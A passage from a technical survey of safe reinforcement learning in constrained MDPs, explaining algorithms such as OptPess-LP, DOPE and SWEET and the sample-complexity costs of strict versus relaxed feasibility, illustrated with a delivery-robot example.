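4. It forecasts the baseline's cost with the raised costs. If the result is at least (b + c₀)/2, it runs the baseline. Otherwise it solves a linear program for the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those with a raised cost of at most b.

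The safety proof follows from step 3. At every step of an episode, the amount added to the forecast cost is at least as large as any underestimate the model could make there, so the raised forecast is never below the true cost. With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for all policies in all episodes at once.

The threshold in step 4 is halfway between the baseline's cost and the limit. In the example it is 8, so with an allowance of 400/√n and exact forecasts, OptPess-LP would switch away from the baseline at n = 40,000 instead of 10,000. By then it has 2 units of budget available for other policies.

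High cost estimates discourage the learner from trying anything new, so OptPess-LP also raises the estimated rewards. The reward bonus is 1 + 4H/ρ times the amount added to the cost estimate, or 21 times in the example. This offsets the reward lost by mixing with the baseline, so the chosen policy's forecast reward is at least the true reward of the best safe policy. If the policy earns less than that, its forecast was too high, which can only happen if it visits pairs with little data. A bad episode therefore improves the model, and a pigeonhole argument limits the total loss.

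Up to constants and logarithms, the number of episodes on the baseline is at most H⁴S³A/min(ρ, ρ²), and the regret is at most

$$\frac{H^3}{\rho}\sqrt{S^3AK}+\frac{H^5S^3A}{\min(\rho,\rho^2)}.$$

The allowance in the proof is far larger than 400/√n. With 10 states, 4 actions, a billion episodes, δ = 0.05 and a baseline that follows the same path every time, the total allowance is about 24,000/√n, and OptPess-LP leaves the baseline only after about 143 million episodes. Even then, with 2 units of budget to spare, the planner can use an untried action in at most about one episode in 600. This is because the formula treats an untried action as if it had one visit, which raises its cost by about 1,200, although a whole episode can't cost more than 20.

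### DOPE

When Bura and colleagues implemented OptPess-LP, they found that it kept choosing the baseline for long stretches. Their own algorithm, DOPE ("Doubly Optimistic and Pessimistic Exploration"), likewise raises the estimated costs and rewards. It runs the baseline for a number of episodes fixed in advance, of order S²AH⁴/ρ², and then solves an extended linear program like the one in OptCMDP.

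Because this program also optimizes over the transition model, it can make an unsafe policy look safe, as it did for the robot crossing the hall. DOPE's raised costs must also cover this error. The chosen model and the true one both lie within the intervals around the estimate, so each transition probability can differ between them by up to twice the interval's half-width. As in the simulation lemma, subtracting a constant from the later costs halves their maximum effect, from H to H/2. Multiplying H/2 by twice the sum of the half-widths gives H times that sum, which is the amount DOPE adds to the cost of each pair for transition errors.

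The intervals themselves are also narrower than in OptPess-LP. For a transition with estimated probability P̂, the half-width is

$$\sqrt{\frac{4\hat P(1-\hat P)L}{N}}+\frac{14L}{3N},\qquad L=\ln\frac{2SAHK}{\delta}.$$

If an action always has the same outcome, the first term is zero and the rest shrinks as 1/N instead of 1/√N. For the baseline that follows the same path every time, DOPE's program has a solution after about 160,000 episodes, while OptPess-LP needs 143 million to leave the baseline.

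With high probability, every policy that DOPE runs is safe, and its regret is at most of order

$$\frac{SH^3}{\rho}\sqrt{AK}.$$

This is smaller than the main term for OptPess-LP by a factor of √S. DOPE's narrower intervals seem to account for the whole factor, although Bura and colleagues emphasize the double optimism. The main terms of DOPE's half-widths, summed over all next states, grow with √S, while the allowance in OptPess-LP grows with S.

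For 10 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and a margin of 4, the DOPE bound is 40,000√K, again without constants and logarithms. The corresponding bound for OptCMDP, which violates the limit while it learns, was 8,000√K. Guaranteeing safety in every episode therefore makes the bound H/ρ = 5 times as large. Both bounds are well above the known lower bound for problems without a cost limit, √(SAH³K), which is about 570√K here. Liu, Li and Yang point out that part of this difference comes from the L1 argument.

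Bura and colleagues compared the algorithms on small simulated problems, averaging over 20 runs. In one problem, a wireless base station sends video to a device with a buffer for 20 packets, and the learner may use the fast connection in at most 5 of 10 steps on average. The baseline was the best policy for a limit one fifth as high. DOPE and OptPess-LP never violated the limit, while OptCMDP violated it heavily. DOPE's regret began to level off after the baseline phase, but OptPess-LP's regret was still growing linearly.

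A baseline with a cost closer to the limit led to lower regret in these simulations, although the theorem gives a higher bound for a smaller margin. A less cautious baseline can collect more reward before the learner switches away from it, which a worst-case bound doesn't account for. The differences were moderate, so the choice of baseline was not critical in these problems.

### Loosening the budget too soon

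An owner who sees the learner waste thousands of episodes on the baseline may want to raise the planning budget faster. Suppose the owner sets the tightening to 40,000/n while the model's error can still be as large as 400/√n. Both are 4 at n = 10,000. At n = 40,000 the tightening is only 1, so the planner may use a budget of 9. But the model may still underestimate costs by 2, so the true cost can reach 11, which is 1 over the actual limit. The possible excess shrinks after that but never disappears. Over the first million episodes it could add up to about 536,000, and the total keeps growing as √K, the same order of growth as for a learner that never tightened its budget.

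This worst case is more likely than it may seem, because the planner searches for high reward within the budget, and policies whose costs the model underestimates appear to offer more reward for the same cost.

Loosening too slowly is safe but increases regret. With a tightening of 40/n^{1/4}, which is also 4 at n = 10,000, the learner still gives up 2 units of budget at n = 160,000, and its regret grows with K^{3/4}.

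A second mistake is to use one schedule for all policies, as the example did for simplicity. If the learner runs the baseline 160,000 times, it learns a lot about the states the baseline visits and nothing about the others. A tightening of 1 may be enough for a policy that resembles the baseline but far too little for one that takes a new route. OptPess-LP and DOPE avoid this by computing the allowance from the visits to each state-action pair, so a policy never becomes acceptable just because many episodes have passed.

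### Proved schedules and tuned ones

Liu, Zhou and colleagues also analyse a schedule that does depend only on the episode number. Their second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, is for the learner that knows only the cost c₀ of some safe policy. In episode k it plans with the budget b − ε_k, where

$$\varepsilon_k=5H^2\sqrt{S^3A}\;\frac{\ell_k+1}{\sqrt{k\,\ell_k}},\qquad \ell_k=\ln\frac{16S^2AHk}{\delta}.$$

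This algorithm uses *low* estimates of the costs, so its only safety margin is ε_k, the amount by which it tightens the budget. It enforces the budget through a Lagrange multiplier, and early policies may be unsafe. The total violation still stays bounded, because the model's underestimates add up to at most about 8H²√(S³AK·ln K), while the tightening adds up to about 10H²√(S³AK·ln K). The difference also covers the growth of the multiplier, so the learner eventually incurs less cost than its budget allows and makes up for the early violations. This works only because the paper's measure of violation lets episodes below the limit offset those above it.

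The formula is of little practical use for setting the tightening. With 10 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and δ = 0.05, the first tightening is about 500,000, while the limit is only 10. It takes about 170 billion episodes to fall to 2, which is half the margin.

Practical methods often tune the tightening instead. AlwaysSafe, which was included in DOPE's simulations, chooses it heuristically. It avoids violations when the safety-relevant part of the model can be separated from the rest, but it has no regret bound. Bura and colleagues tested two versions, and neither reached √K growth in its regret in the episodes shown.

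*Conservative and Adaptive Penalty* (Ma and colleagues, 2021) adds a multiple of the model's uncertainty to the predicted costs. A theorem guarantees that if the multiple is large enough to cover the model error, every policy that meets the limit with the added penalty also meets it in the real environment, including the policies used during learning. The required multiple is hard to know in advance and can make the policy very cautious, so the algorithm instead tunes it from measured costs, raising it when they exceed the limit and lowering it when they stay below.

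The theorem no longer covers a multiple chosen in this way. A low measured cost shows that the last policy was safe, but the next policy may visit states where the model is less accurate. The penalty also rises only after a violation. Suppose the right allowance is 2 and feedback has lowered it to 0.5. A policy with a forecast cost of 9.5 then passes the test, although its true cost may be 11.5. The adjustment speeds up learning, but some episodes may exceed the limit.

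### Exploring before the reward is known

Sometimes the owner wants to collect data first and decide later what the robot should do. Huang and colleagues study this case with a safe baseline. Their algorithm, SWEET ("Safe reWard-frEe ExploraTion"), has access to the cost function but not the reward while it explores. It then receives a reward function, and possibly a new cost function with a new limit, and must return a near-optimal, strictly feasible policy without collecting more data.

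SWEET uses a function U(π) that bounds the model's forecast error for policy π, whatever the reward or cost. A policy is permitted if its forecast cost plus U(π) is within the limit. SWEET runs the baseline until the baseline meets this condition by some margin. After that, it runs the permitted policy with the largest U(π), because the model's forecast is most uncertain for that policy. It stops when the largest U(π) among the permitted policies falls below a threshold.

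The new limit may allow policies that were forbidden during exploration. SWEET can't run such a policy on its own while exploring, but it can mix it with the baseline. Suppose a mixture that uses the forbidden policy in 10% of episodes and the baseline in the rest is permitted. The proof requires U to be concave, so the mixture's U is at least 10% of the forbidden policy's U plus 90% of the baseline's. If the mixture's U is at most 0.001, the forbidden policy's U is therefore at most 0.01. A small error bound on the permitted policies thus implies a larger bound on all the others.

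Huang and colleagues make U concave by capping the accumulated uncertainty at the largest possible total for an episode. They cap the average over the policy's actions in each state, whereas the usual method caps each action separately. The cap also prevents the impossibly high penalty that a single untried action has in OptPess-LP.

Let ζ be the Slater gap during exploration, with costs and rewards scaled so that an episode's total is at most 1. If only the exploration has to be safe, the tabular version of SWEET stops after a number of episodes of order

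$$\frac{HS^2A}{\zeta^2}\Big(\frac1{\varepsilon^2}+\frac1{\rho^2}\Big),$$

up to logarithms. If the final policy must also respect a new limit with a gap of at least ζ_min, 1/ε² becomes 1/(ε²ζ_min²). Without any cost limit, the corresponding number is HS²A/ε².

The title's claim of "nearly no additional" samples therefore depends on treating the gaps as constants. In the running example, the margin of 4 out of 20 becomes 0.2. If no policy costs less than the baseline, ζ is 0.2 too, and for small ε safe exploration takes 25 times as many episodes. If a new limit also leaves a gap of 0.2, the factor is 625.

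Still, SWEET combines properties that the algorithms discussed so far in this section lack. It is safe in every episode, its stopping test depends on the data, and the theorem bounds the time until the test succeeds. When it stops, it also returns a strictly feasible, near-optimal policy.

Huang and colleagues extend the method to *low-rank* MDPs, in which a small number d of unknown features determines the transitions. To learn these features, the algorithm has to take some random actions. In each episode it may replace the planned action with a random one at two steps, with probability ρ/6 each. Because an episode's total cost is at most 1, this adds at most ρ/3 to the expected cost. SWEET therefore subtracts ρ/3 from the planning budget, in addition to the allowance for model error. This second deduction doesn't shrink with more data, because the random actions continue until exploration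 ends.

### Reaching a goal with a limited risk

The limits so far apply to an average cost, which doesn't show how many episodes go wrong. In a *reach-avoid* problem, an episode ends when the robot reaches a goal, and the limit applies to the probability that it enters an unsafe state first. This probability equals the expected total cost if each step until the first unsafe state has a cost equal to the probability that the next state is unsafe. The planner can therefore still use a linear program.

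Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2026) present two algorithms for this problem in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Problems with Entropy Regularization*. The algorithms construct the baseline instead of assuming one. They require prior knowledge of one fairly safe action in each state from which an unsafe state can be reached in one step, and of a maximum episode length T_max. If the risk per step is at most b/T_max, the risk over a whole episode is at most b.

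In the paper's simulation, the limit is 0.5 and T_max is 5, so the learner can accept a risk of 0.1 per step. The known actions carry no risk, so the learner takes them with probability 0.9 and another action otherwise. The resulting baseline enters the unsafe state in about one episode in ten, well below the limit, because few episodes last five steps.

The maximum length is a strong assumption. A robot that opens a stuck door with probability one half on each attempt will eventually get through, but no fixed number of attempts guarantees it.

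The first algorithm, pSRL, resembles DOPE. It raises the estimated risk of each action, adds an exploration bonus and solves an extended linear program. If the program has no solution, it runs the baseline. With high probability every policy is safe, and the regret is at most of order

$$\frac{S}{\rho}\sqrt{A\,T_{\max}^3K},$$

up to logarithms, where ρ is now the limit on the risk minus the baseline's risk.

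The optimum of a linear program lies at a corner of the set of permitted solutions, so a small change in the estimates can move it to a different corner and change the policy abruptly. The second algorithm, ER-pSRL, replaces the exploration bonus with an *entropy* term, which favours solutions that spread visits over more state-action pairs. The optimum then moves smoothly as the estimates change. In a simulation with five states and two actions, the reward lost per episode fluctuated strongly with pSRL and much less with ER-pSRL. Unsafe states end the episode in this simulation, although the theory was designed to let the robot leave them.

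Mazumdar and colleagues prove the same safety guarantee for ER-pSRL and state a regret bound without the factor 1/ρ. If this is right, a baseline that barely meets the limit no longer increases the bound's main term. But the algorithm still depends on the margin, because the weight of the entropy term contains 1/ρ. ER-pSRL also uses the same raised risk estimates as pSRL, so the entropy term can't make the planning problem solvable earlier. If the baseline is the safest policy and has a margin of 0.01, the raised estimates have to come within 0.01 of the true risk before the learner can leave the baseline. If the errors shrink as 1/√n, this takes 100 times as many episodes as with a margin of 0.1.

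## What it costs to demand an exactly safe final policy

A learner with a simulator needs no safe baseline, since only the policy it returns has to satisfy the safety limit. Vaswani and colleagues asked how much more data the learner needs if that policy must satisfy the limit exactly (strict feasibility) rather than within ε (relaxed feasibility). Their upper and lower bounds on the amount of data match up to logarithmic factors.

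They study discounted problems with known rewards and costs between 0 and 1 per step, so the discounted total of either over an infinite run is at most 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ = 0.9. They set a lower limit on the total of a second reward, u per step, which we convert to an upper limit on cost by treating 1 − u as the cost. If γ = 0.9, requiring u to total at least 7 is the same as requiring the cost to total at most 10 − 7 = 3. The Slater gap ζ stays the same.

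### Planning with a price on cost

The algorithm collects all its data in the first step, and the rest is computation:

1. For every state-action pair, draw N next states from the simulator and use their frequencies as the learned model.
2. Add a tiny random number between 0 and ω to each reward.
3. Starting from a price of λ = 0 per unit of cost, find the policy π_t that maximizes reward minus λ times cost in the learned model. This is an ordinary MDP without a limit.
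4. Change the price to λ + η(Ĵ_c(π_t) − b′), where Ĵ_c is the forecast cost, b′ the planning budget and η a step size. Keep the price between 0 and a maximum U, and round it to the nearest point on a fine grid.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 T times and return the mixture of all T policies, which draws one of them at random and follows it for the whole run.

The delivery robot from the first section shows why the mixture approaches the optimal split between the two routes. Suppose the model is exact, b′ = 0.10, η = 1, and the planner breaks ties in favor of the lobby. The price rises by 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 each time the planner picks the lobby and falls by 0.05 each time it picks the corridor. After eight lobby plans the price reaches 1.6, where the two routes tie. From then on the planner picks the lobby exactly once in every five rounds, which is the optimal share. After 1,008 rounds, 208 of the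 policies use the lobby, so the mixture's expected cost is 0.1016. The excess of 0.0016 is the final price divided by the number of rounds, and running more rounds can make it arbitrarily small.

This is the same oscillation that made Lagrangian methods unsafe during learning. Here it happens inside a computer, so it harms nobody, but it affects how the owner may use the result. If the robot draws a new policy for each delivery, its expected cost is 0.1016. If the owner draws one policy and installs it permanently, there is a 21% chance that the robot will take the lobby every time and average 0.30 bumps per delivery.

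A single linear program would find the mixture. The algorithm plans repeatedly to support the proof, which must again handle a policy that depends on the samples. Separating the steps doesn't help here, because a discounted problem uses the same estimated transitions at every step.

Vaswani and colleagues adapt a technique from work on unconstrained MDPs. They take one state-action pair and replace its transitions in the model with a loop that stays in the same state and gives a fixed reward. If that reward has the right value, the best policy is the same as before, even though the model no longer uses the pair's samples. The right value is unknown, but the proof can use a grid of values as long as a small error in the value doesn't change the policy. With high probability, the random numbers from step 2 ensure this by making one action in each state better than the others by a definite margin.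 The grid of Lagrange multipliers from step 4 lets the argument cover every multiplier, as in the proof by Liu, Li and Yang.

The result is a bound on the error in the mixture's forecast cost,

$$\big|\hat J_c(\bar\pi)-J_c(\bar\pi)\big|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{C}{N(1-\gamma)^3}},$$

where π̄ is the mixture and C contains only constants and logarithms. The error in the forecast reward is at most twice as large. For a planner that solves the constrained problem by any other method, such as a linear program, the known bound on the total number of samples has an extra factor of S.

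### A budget slightly above the limit

For relaxed feasibility, the planner uses the budget b′ = b + 3ε/8. The proof allows an error of up to 3ε/8 in the model's cost predictions and a planning error of ε/4, which remains because T is finite.

As with the simulation lemma, the looser budget ensures that the best safe policy π* passes the planner's test. The mixture's true cost can exceed that looser budget by the planning error plus the model error, so it is at most b + 3ε/8 + ε/4 + 3ε/8 = b + ε.

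The reward guarantee uses up its allowance in the same way. The random numbers from step 2, the planning error and the model errors for π* and for the mixture contribute at most ε/4 each. To get the model errors this low, the learner needs N of order 1/((1 − γ)³ε²), and the total over all state-action pairs is

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

An ordinary MDP is a CMDP whose cost limit never matters, and the known lower bound for ordinary MDPs has the same form. So in this setting the cost limit doesn't worsen the rate, provided the final policy may exceed the limit by ε. The result also doesn't depend on the Slater gap, because relaxing the limit creates slack even if the safest policy only just meets the original limit.

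### A budget slightly below the limit

Strict feasibility requires a planning budget of b′ = b − Δ. If the planning error is at most Δ/5 and the model error is at most 4Δ/5, the mixture's true cost is at most b − Δ + Δ/5 + 4Δ/5 = b.

The Lagrange multiplier λ* of the planner's problem measures how much reward is lost per unit of tightening. It is the penalty per unit of cost at which the planner just uses up its budget. For the robot, λ* is 1.6, so tightening the budget by 0.01 reduces reward by 0.016. The proof has to allow for twice this loss, because the model may overestimate the cost of the best safe policy by Δ. It therefore compares the rewards the planner can achieve with budgets of b − Δ and b + Δ, which differ by at most 2Δλ*.

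How large can λ* be? After paying the price for its cost, no policy in the model does better than the planner's choice. Consider the safest policy. In reality it stays below the limit by ζ, and after subtracting the tightening and the model error, it still leaves at least ζ/2 of the planner's budget unused. It therefore pays at least λ*ζ/2 less than a policy that uses the whole budget. If it still does no better overall, it must earn at least λ*ζ/2 less reward. But the rewards of two policies can't differ by more than (1 + ω)/(1 − γ), so

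$$\lambda^*\le\frac{2(1+\omega)}{\zeta(1-\gamma)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 2\Delta\lambda^*\le\frac{4(1+\omega)\,\Delta}{\zeta(1-\gamma)}.$$

To keep this loss to a fraction of ε, the tightening must be proportional to ε(1 − γ)ζ. The model error has to be smaller than the tightening, and the number of samples grows with the inverse square of the model error. Replacing ε by ε(1 − γ)ζ in the relaxed bound gives

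$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}\right).$$

The paper uses two values for the tightening Δ. The theorem gives Δ = ε(1 − γ)ζ/20 in both the main text and the appendix, but the proof sketch and the full proof use 40 in the denominator. The proof also works with 20. The tightening then adds up to 0.22ε of error, slightly more than the ε/5 allotted to it, but the planning error is at most 0.01ε, far less than its own allotment of ε/5. Using 40 requires four times as many samples but doesn't change the rate.

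### From 400,000 samples to 10 million

For 20 states, 5 actions, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.5 and ζ = 2, relaxed feasibility requires 100 × 1,000 × 4 = 400,000 samples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Strict feasibility requires 100 × 100,000 × 4/4 = 10 million, or 25 times as many.

In both cases the planner's budget is very close to the limit b, on a scale where the total cost can reach 10. The budget is b + 0.1875 with relaxed feasibility and, using the value from the proof, b − 0.0025 with strict feasibility. The owner therefore gives up almost none of the budget by demanding strict feasibility. Strict feasibility requires more samples because the model has to be accurate enough for such a small margin to be sufficient.

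| Slater gap ζ | Share of the largest possible cost | Tightening Δ | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0.0125 | 400,000 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.0025 | 10 million |
| 1 | 10% | 0.00125 | 40 million |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.000125 | 4 billion |
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 0.0000125 | 400 billion |

Strict feasibility multiplies the sample count by 1/(ζ(1 − γ))², where ζ(1 − γ) is the share in the second column. In the first row, the limit equals the largest possible cost, so no policy can break it and strict feasibility requires no extra samples. The fifth power of 1/(1 − γ) is a little misleading, because if a longer horizon increases the gap ζ in proportion to the largest possible cost, the count for strict feasibility grows with the third power, as it does for relaxed feasibility.

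The constants in the proofs matter for a problem of this size. With them and 95% confidence, relaxed feasibility takes about 110 billion samples, and strict feasibility takes over 100 trillion. The L1 argument from the simulation lemma, adapted to discounting, gives the same guarantees with about 140 million and 5 billion samples. Its count per state-action pair grows with the number of states, so for relaxed feasibility the 2022 theorem needs fewer samples only when there are at least about 30,000 states. The stated number of planning rounds, T, is also large, at about 420 million for relaxed feasibility and 2.6 trillion for strict feasibility. An engineer would do better to solve a linear program, and could use the theorem to see how the required data grows with the problem.

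To achieve strict feasibility, the algorithm needs ζ as an input to set the constraint tightening and the number of samples. Vaswani and colleagues show that an estimate of ζ within a factor of two is enough, and that obtaining it takes about SA/((1 − γ)³ζ²) additional queries. In the example, this is 25,000 queries, or 0.25% of the main sample.

Finding the lowest achievable cost is an ordinary MDP with cost in place of reward, and the learner must estimate that cost with an error somewhat below the gap ζ. Since it doesn't know ζ, it starts with a rough estimate and keeps halving the error until the estimated gap is clearly larger than the error. A smaller gap takes longer to measure, which explains the order of this count. If the gap is zero, the halving never ends.

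### Why no algorithm can avoid the extra samples

Vaswani and colleagues use a problem with just two actions, called arms, to explain why a cleverer algorithm that did without the tightening wouldn't help. Arm 1 earns the maximum reward of 1/(1 − γ) = 10 and exceeds the cost limit by ζ. Arm 2 earns nothing and stays below the limit by ζ. The best safe policy plays each arm half the time and earns 5.

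Suppose the learner knows everything exactly except the cost of arm 2, which it overestimates by ε′. To stay within the limit, it now plays arm 2 with probability

$$\frac{\zeta}{2\zeta-\varepsilon'}\approx\frac12+\frac{\varepsilon'}{4\zeta},$$

and loses about 10ε′/(4ζ) in reward. With ζ = 2, an error of 0.4 costs about 0.5. With ζ = 0.1, an error of only 0.02 costs the same amount. If the learner *underestimates* the cost instead, it plays arm 1 too often and breaks the limit. It can't tell which way it has erred, so only a more accurate estimate will do. Relaxed feasibility avoids the problem because the learner can play the arms equally often and let the allowed excess of ε absorb the error.

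To turn this into a lower bound, the proof uses a family of CMDPs in which the crucial cost is hard to find. A tree of routing states leads to S + 1 workstations. At each workstation, the learner can either take a safe exit without reward (arm 2) or start work (arm 1), which earns 1 per step until the job ends. The action affects the probability that the job continues another step, and a longer job has a lower total cost.

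In the reference problem, the single action at one special workstation keeps the job going slightly longer than any other. Each variant changes one of the S·A actions at the other workstations so that it keeps the job going even longer. The actions' own rewards differ only by order ε′ = ε(1 − γ)ζ, which is too small to matter to a learner that wants an error of ε. But the better action also has a slightly lower cost, so a safe policy can work more often, which raises its reward by order ε. A learner that succeeds on every problem in the family must therefore identify the better action.

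The chance that a job ends in a given step is of order 1 − γ, and the better action changes it by about (1 − γ)²ε′. Detecting such a change takes about

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{\big((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon'\big)^2}=\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon'^2}=\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}$$

samples. Any of the S·A actions could be the better one, so the learner has to test them all, and the product matches the upper bound up to logarithms. The theorem covers discount factors close to 1 and small values of ε and δ. It applies to every algorithm that achieves strict feasibility, whether or not it uses a model.

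### Several limits at once

A robot may have limits on collisions, energy use and noise. Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos (2025), in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, extend the algorithm to M limits by giving each cost its own price. Up to logarithms, they obtain

$$\frac{M\,SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}\ \text{(relaxed)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{M^3SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}\ \text{(strict)}.$$

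With three limits and the numbers from the example, this is 1.2 million and 270 million samples.

Strict feasibility requires a new assumption that a single policy satisfies all the limits with room to spare, and ζ is that policy's smallest margin. A separate safe policy for each limit isn't enough. For example, the quietest route may use too much energy, and the most efficient route may be too loud. The learner also needs a positive lower bound on ζ, and Buckley and colleagues leave open how hard it is to estimate one.

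The factor of M in the relaxed bound comes from the grid of values for the M Lagrange multipliers. A grid with 1,000 values for each multiplier has 1,000^M combinations, whose logarithm is proportional to M. The bound for the linear-programming approach of HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues grows only with log M but has an extra factor of S, so the newer bound is lower when there are far fewer limits than states.

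Buckley and colleagues attribute the cube in the strict bound to the grid as well. However, their bound on the reward lost to tightening has a separate factor of M, which forces each tightening to be M times smaller and so multiplies the sample count by M². This separate factor looks avoidable, because the argument that bounded a single Lagrange multiplier also bounds the sum of all M multipliers by 2(1 + ω)/(ζ(1 − γ)), since the safe policy saves at least ζ/2 on every cost at once. The reward lost by tightening all the budgets depends only on that sum, so it need not grow with M. Buckley and colleagues also suspect that the cube isn't optimal, since an earlier model-free algorithm by Bai and colleagues has only a factor of M, though with the sixth power of 1/(1 − γ).

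### Features in place of a table

All these counts grow with the number of states, which rules out problems with millions of them. Liu, Yang and Vaswani (2025), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model*, assume a linear MDP with d known features, in which the costs are linear in the features too. The sample counts no longer depend on S or A:

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}\right)\ \text{(relaxed)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\tilde O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{(1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}\right)\ \text{(strict)}.$$

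With 10 features and the same γ, ε and ζ as before, the linear bounds are 4 million samples for relaxed feasibility and 100 million for strict feasibility. Both are higher than the bounds for the table with 20 states, but a table with a million states and 5 actions would need 20 billion samples for relaxed feasibility alone. The linear bound is lower than the tabular bound from about 1,000 state-action pairs.

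The learner samples only a small *core set* of state-action pairs, whose size is proportional to d up to logarithmic factors. It chooses pairs whose features cover those of all the others, so it can infer values for the rest. The method is model-free because it estimates values without building a transition model.

The paper separates the effect of strict feasibility from the choice of planner. Suppose some planner, of whatever kind, finds near-optimal policies for ordinary MDPs and evaluates their costs, both with an error of at most f. For relaxed feasibility, the planning budget is b + 2f, and the returned mixture loses at most 4f in reward and exceeds the limit by at most 6f. For strict feasibility, the budget is b − 4f, and the loss in reward is at most

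$$\frac{16f}{\zeta(1-\gamma)},$$

provided f is at most ζ/6. With γ = 0.9 and ζ = 2, this is 80f. To achieve ε = 0.5, the planner's error must therefore be below 0.083 for relaxed feasibility and below 0.00625 for strict feasibility. A better planner reduces f, but it doesn't remove the factor 1/(ζ(1 − γ)).

For linear MDPs without a limit, the lower bound is d²/((1 − γ)³ε²), so the relaxed bound may be too high by a factor of 1/(1 − γ). Liu and colleagues conjecture that the strict bound's dependence on d, ε and ζ is the best possible. Their method recovers both bounds from 2022 in the tabular case, which shows that a learner doesn't need a transition model to reach the optimal rate. The main weakness is that the bounds assume a known feature map that describes the transitions, and an engineer can't easily check this assumption for a real robot.

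### Long-run averages

Discounting makes early collisions count for more than late ones, which is odd for a robot that runs for years. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* measures reward and cost by their long-run averages per step instead. Without a discount factor, two other quantities replace 1/(1 − γ) as the limit on how long a mistake can matter.

One is the *bias span* W, which the paper calls H. It measures how much the starting state matters. If a robot that starts in the best state collects at most 6 more in total reward than one that starts in the worst state, relative to their long-run averages, then W is 6. The other is the *transient time* B, the longest expected time before the robot enters a group of states that it will keep revisiting forever. Up to logarithms, the sample counts are

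$$\frac{SA(B+W)}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{(relaxed)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{SA(B+W)}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}\ \text{(strict)},$$

where ε and ζ now refer to averages per step. For comparison with the discounted example, divide its ε and ζ by 10, which gives 0.05 and 0.2, and let B + W be 10. With 100 state-action pairs, the counts are again 400,000 and 10 million. B + W thus has the role that the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) had before.

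The algorithm solves a discounted problem with γ so close to 1 that the discounted and average values nearly agree. In the example, relaxed feasibility requires an effective horizon of 3,200 steps. The general discounted bound would then give 128 million samples, because it allows for mistakes whose effects last the entire horizon. The paper avoids this by assuming that the random variation in the discounted totals grows only with the square root of B + W. This condition and the bounds W and B must hold for every deterministic policy, and the learner must know W and B in advance. The planning budget is b + ε/4 for relaxed feasibility and b − εζ/32 for strict feasibility.

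The part of the lower bound that grows with W applies to any algorithm, including adaptive ones that use earlier results to decide where to sample next. The part that grows with B applies only to algorithms that sample every state-action pair equally often, so an adaptive algorithm might do better when the transient time dominates.

Strict feasibility also guarantees only that the returned mixture meets the limit on average over the draw of a policy. The mixture draws one deterministic policy at the start and follows it forever, so if each delivery robot installs a single route this way, some robots may stay above the limit permanently.

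### Problems that are easier than the worst case

All the sample counts in this section so far grow with 1/ε². Jiang and Ye (2024), in *Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process*, obtain a count of order

$$\frac{1}{g\,\varepsilon}\,\log^2\frac1\varepsilon,$$

where g is a constant that measures how easy the particular problem is. It doesn't depend on ε.

The analysis uses the linear program for CMDPs, whose best solution lies at a corner. The actions the policy uses and the limits it exhausts determine the corner. For the delivery robot, the best corner uses both routes and exhausts the collision budget. The constant g reflects how clearly the best corner differs from the others. If the difference is clear, the learner can rule out the other corners with an amount of data that doesn't depend on ε.

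The learner then keeps to the best corner and solves the program again in each round with the remaining budget. If it has used too much of the budget so far, less is left for later rounds, so errors in opposite directions offset each other. The accumulated error grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, and the average error after n rounds is roughly 1/n instead of 1/√n.

This doesn't contradict the lower bound, because that bound lets an adversary choose a new problem for each ε. In the family with the workstations, the actions become harder to tell apart in proportion to ε. If g shrinks in proportion to ε too, 1/(gε) again grows as 1/ε². On a fixed problem, g stays the same as ε shrinks. If g = 0.1, an error of 0.001 takes 10,000 samples instead of a million, ignoring logarithmic factors.

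The two kinds of result also differ in what they guarantee about a single run. Even if the robot knows that it should mix the two routes, its estimate of the lobby's bump probability after n crossings is typically off by about 1/√n, and the share of deliveries it sends through the lobby is off by a similar amount. A rate of 1/ε can therefore hold only for expected errors, where runs that end slightly above the limit offset runs that end slightly below it. An owner who wants 95% confidence that the installed policy is within the limit needs an accurate estimate of the bump probability in that one run, and the data required for this grows as 1/ε² even on an easy problem.

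## The same bounds without a simulator

A robot learning in a real building has to get through a rarely open door before it can collect samples from the room behind it, and the policy that takes it there may exceed the cost limit. Liu, Li and Yang prove that such a learner can match the bounds of Vaswani and colleagues, counting episodes instead of simulator samples. They study episodes of H steps with known rewards and costs between 0 and 1 per step. The transition probabilities may differ from step to step, so the learner estimates them separately for each of the SAH combinations of state, action and step.

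### Why the usual proofs fail

The error in a policy's forecast is a sum of terms (P̂ − P)V̂_{h+1}, and V̂_{h+1} depends on the same data as P̂. The L1 bound ignores this dependence at the price of an extra factor of S. For problems without a cost limit, Azar, Osband and Munos avoided that factor in 2017 by splitting the forecast:

$$\hat V_{h+1}=V^*_{h+1}+\big(\hat V_{h+1}-V^*_{h+1}\big).$$

The value of the best policy, V*, doesn't depend on the data, so Bernstein's inequality bounds the first part without a factor of S. The L1 bound is good enough for the second part if that part shrinks as the model improves. To show that it does, the proof uses V̂ ≥ V* ≥ V^π in every state and at every step, where π is the policy the learner runs. The second part is then at most V̂ − V^π, the forecast error itself.

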